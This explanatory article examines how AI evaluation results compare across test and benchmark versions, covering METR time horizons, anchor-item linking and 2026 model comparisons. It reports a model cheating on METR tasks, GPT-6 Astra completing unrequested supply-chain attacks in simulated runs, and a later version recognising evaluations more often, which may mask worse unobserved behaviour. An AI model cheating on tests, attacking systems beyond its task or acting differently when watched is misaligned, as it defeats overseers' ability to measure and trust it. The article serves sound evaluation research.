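The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's capability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits Sol with solving tasks that it bypassed. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a leading model.

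METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The result depends too heavily on how well the evaluators detect cheating and how they treat it, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard ReAct scaffold.

Using the same rule for every model is necessary but doesn't make the comparison fair. A model that never cheats gets the same horizon under all three rules. Under the standard rule, Sol looks about as capable as Opus 4.6, but in some of its failed attempts Sol never tried to solve the task as intended. Cheating may also depend on the prompts and the exact task wording, so a test revision that closes loopholes can change a model's horizon without making any task harder. Reporting the rate of cheating separately would help, since that rate is also relevant to safety.

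METR based its conclusion about risk on other evidence. OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research.

### Newer results from METR

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, along with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. As of August 2026, this was still the last model in the page's update log. Two models with true horizons of 20 and 40 hours could be hard to distinguish on this task suite, because it contains no task longer than 30 hours and few that either model would usually fail.

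METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

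These additions raise the test's ceiling, but they also change what it measures. If later models are better at programming but no better at judgement, adding judgement tasks will make progress look slower. As with the January revision, running older models on the new tasks would separate this effect from a real slowdown.

Reports can also mix up versions of a measure. Newsroom America says the doubling time on METR's original plot was four months, but it was about seven months for the original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025.

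### Linking two versions of a test

When an evaluator can't run every model on both versions of a test, a statistical link can put the scores on one scale. The link has to come from models that were run on both versions or items that appear in both. METR's two suites allow either kind of link, since 14 models have values on both and 102 tasks are the same in both.

Anchor items are items that appear in more than one version of a test. Suppose version 1 of a safety test has 40 anchors and 60 other items, and version 2 keeps the anchors but replaces the other 60. Model A took version 1 before its developer withdrew the model, and model B took version 2.

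| | Anchors | Other items in version 1 | Other items in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 40 (50%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | Not tested |
| Model B | 30 of 40 (75%) | Not tested | 30 of 60 (50%) |

B is the safer model. It scored lower than A on the other items, 50% against 60%, because the new items are harder than the old ones. On the anchors, A's odds of passing are 1 to 1 and B's are 3 to 1, so B's odds are three times A's. For simplicity, this example assumes that the items within each group are equally difficult and that the same ratio holds in every group. B's odds on the new items are 1 to 1, so A's would be 1 to 3, and A would have passed about 25% of them. A's odds on the 60 items that the evaluator replaced were 1.5 to 1, so B's would be 4.5 to 1, and B would have passed about 82% of them.

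The estimate is rough because it depends on only 40 anchors. If the two models' results are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of their odds runs from about 1.2 to 7.7. A's expected score on the new items could therefore be from 11% to 46%, before counting the uncertainty in B's score on those items.

The method assumes that each anchor is equally difficult for every model, so the earlier formula that combines ability and difficulty must use the same difficulty value for A and B. B may pass more anchors than A because it is safer in general, but not because these particular items are easier for it.

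Training on the anchors breaks this assumption. Suppose B is as safe as A, but its developer trained it on the anchors, which raised its score on them from 50% to 75%. B still passes 50% of the new items, and so would A. But the calculation treats B's higher anchor score as a general improvement, so it overestimates how hard the new items are and gives A an expected score of 25% on them. Any later model tested on version 2 will also look safer relative to A than it is.

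Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the anchors private and checking them one by one. If B does much better than expected on a few anchors and about as expected on the rest, those few may have leaked, and the evaluator can recalculate the link without them. This check fails if B's developer trained on all the anchors equally, but a second, unpublished set of anchors would reveal the problem. Anchors can also change without leaking, such as when a new law makes a formerly acceptable answer harmful.

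### Linking whole benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical framework to link separate benchmarks, rather than two versions of one test, in order to track capabilities over years in which one benchmark after another becomes too easy. A benchmark can only compare models that fall between its floor and its ceiling, because models of different ability may all score 0% if it is too hard for them or 100% if it is too easy.

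In a logistic model of this kind, each AI model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

1 / [1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))].

Suppose both slopes are 1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 88% on it has an ability of 2. If the same model scores 50% on a newer benchmark, that benchmark also has a difficulty of 2. Another model that scores 73% on the newer benchmark then has an ability of 3, so the evaluator can predict, without running the old benchmark, that this model would score about 95% on it. Without a model tested on both benchmarks, or a chain of models linking them through other benchmarks, the evaluator would have to guess their relative difficulty.

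A single scale requires the benchmarks to measure roughly the same thing. That is more plausible for capabilities, which tend to rise together, than for safety. On the agent-safety tests that Li and colleagues compared, Grok 4.20 was the worst of the tested models on AgentHarm, which tests refusal of harmful tasks, and the best on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection, at least as published. A statistical model that gives each system a single ability score can't represent both results, so it would treat part of a real difference between risks as noise. Separate scales for the two risks would make more sense.

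The choice of models used to link two benchmarks also matters. If the only models tested on both come from one developer that trained them heavily for the first benchmark, the second will look harder than it is. This is the same error as training on anchor items, but with whole benchmarks instead of single items.

### Three version comparisons from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a pre-release version of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

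The 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was very small or the runs were closely related. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 8 to 37 points. The interval would be wider if the runs repeated a few scenarios.

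The gap can be attributed to the model only if both models were tested with the same scenarios, instructions, scaffold, time limit, safeguards and definition of a completed attack. The two percentages alone don't show whether they were. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so a Sol result with classifiers on would not be comparable.

Even under identical conditions, the gap could reflect differences in skill as well as willingness. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol completed 21% of its attempts while Astra completed 97%, they would succeed in 6.3% and 29.1% of runs, almost exactly the reported figures. Astra would still be more dangerous, but its developer would have no evidence that training had made it more inclined to attack. Counting attempted and completed attacks separately would distinguish the two explanations, as with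 prompt injection.

Two versions can also get similar scores even though one behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Suppose two versions both fail 8% of a test overall and 2% of the cases they recognise as tests. If the share of recognised cases rises from 40% to 70%, the failure rate in the other cases must have risen from 12% to 22%. On this basis, thezvi argues that similar scores on such tests mean developers are losing ground. That is plausible, but researchers disagree about how much recognition changes behaviour, and the argument depends on it.

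OpenAI also adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra after finding that its resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. Results from before and after the adjustment therefore apply to different target systems, even though both are called GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's risk ratings can change because the model, the evidence or the definition of the rating has changed. Anthropic rated risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. The new model might be riskier, new tests might have revealed a risk that Opus 5 shared, or Anthropic might have moved the boundary between the two labels. To find out, someone could rate Opus 5 again with the definition and tests used for Opus 5.5. If it also came out as "low", the new model would not be the reason for the change. Even if risk did increase, the increase could be small, because a slight change near a boundary can change the label.

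METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR's summary of the evaluation does not assess the model's alignment, and METR did not intend it to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A finding that Opus 5.5 was better at AI research would support greater capability as one reason for a higher rating, but it would not show whether the model had become more likely to misuse that capability.
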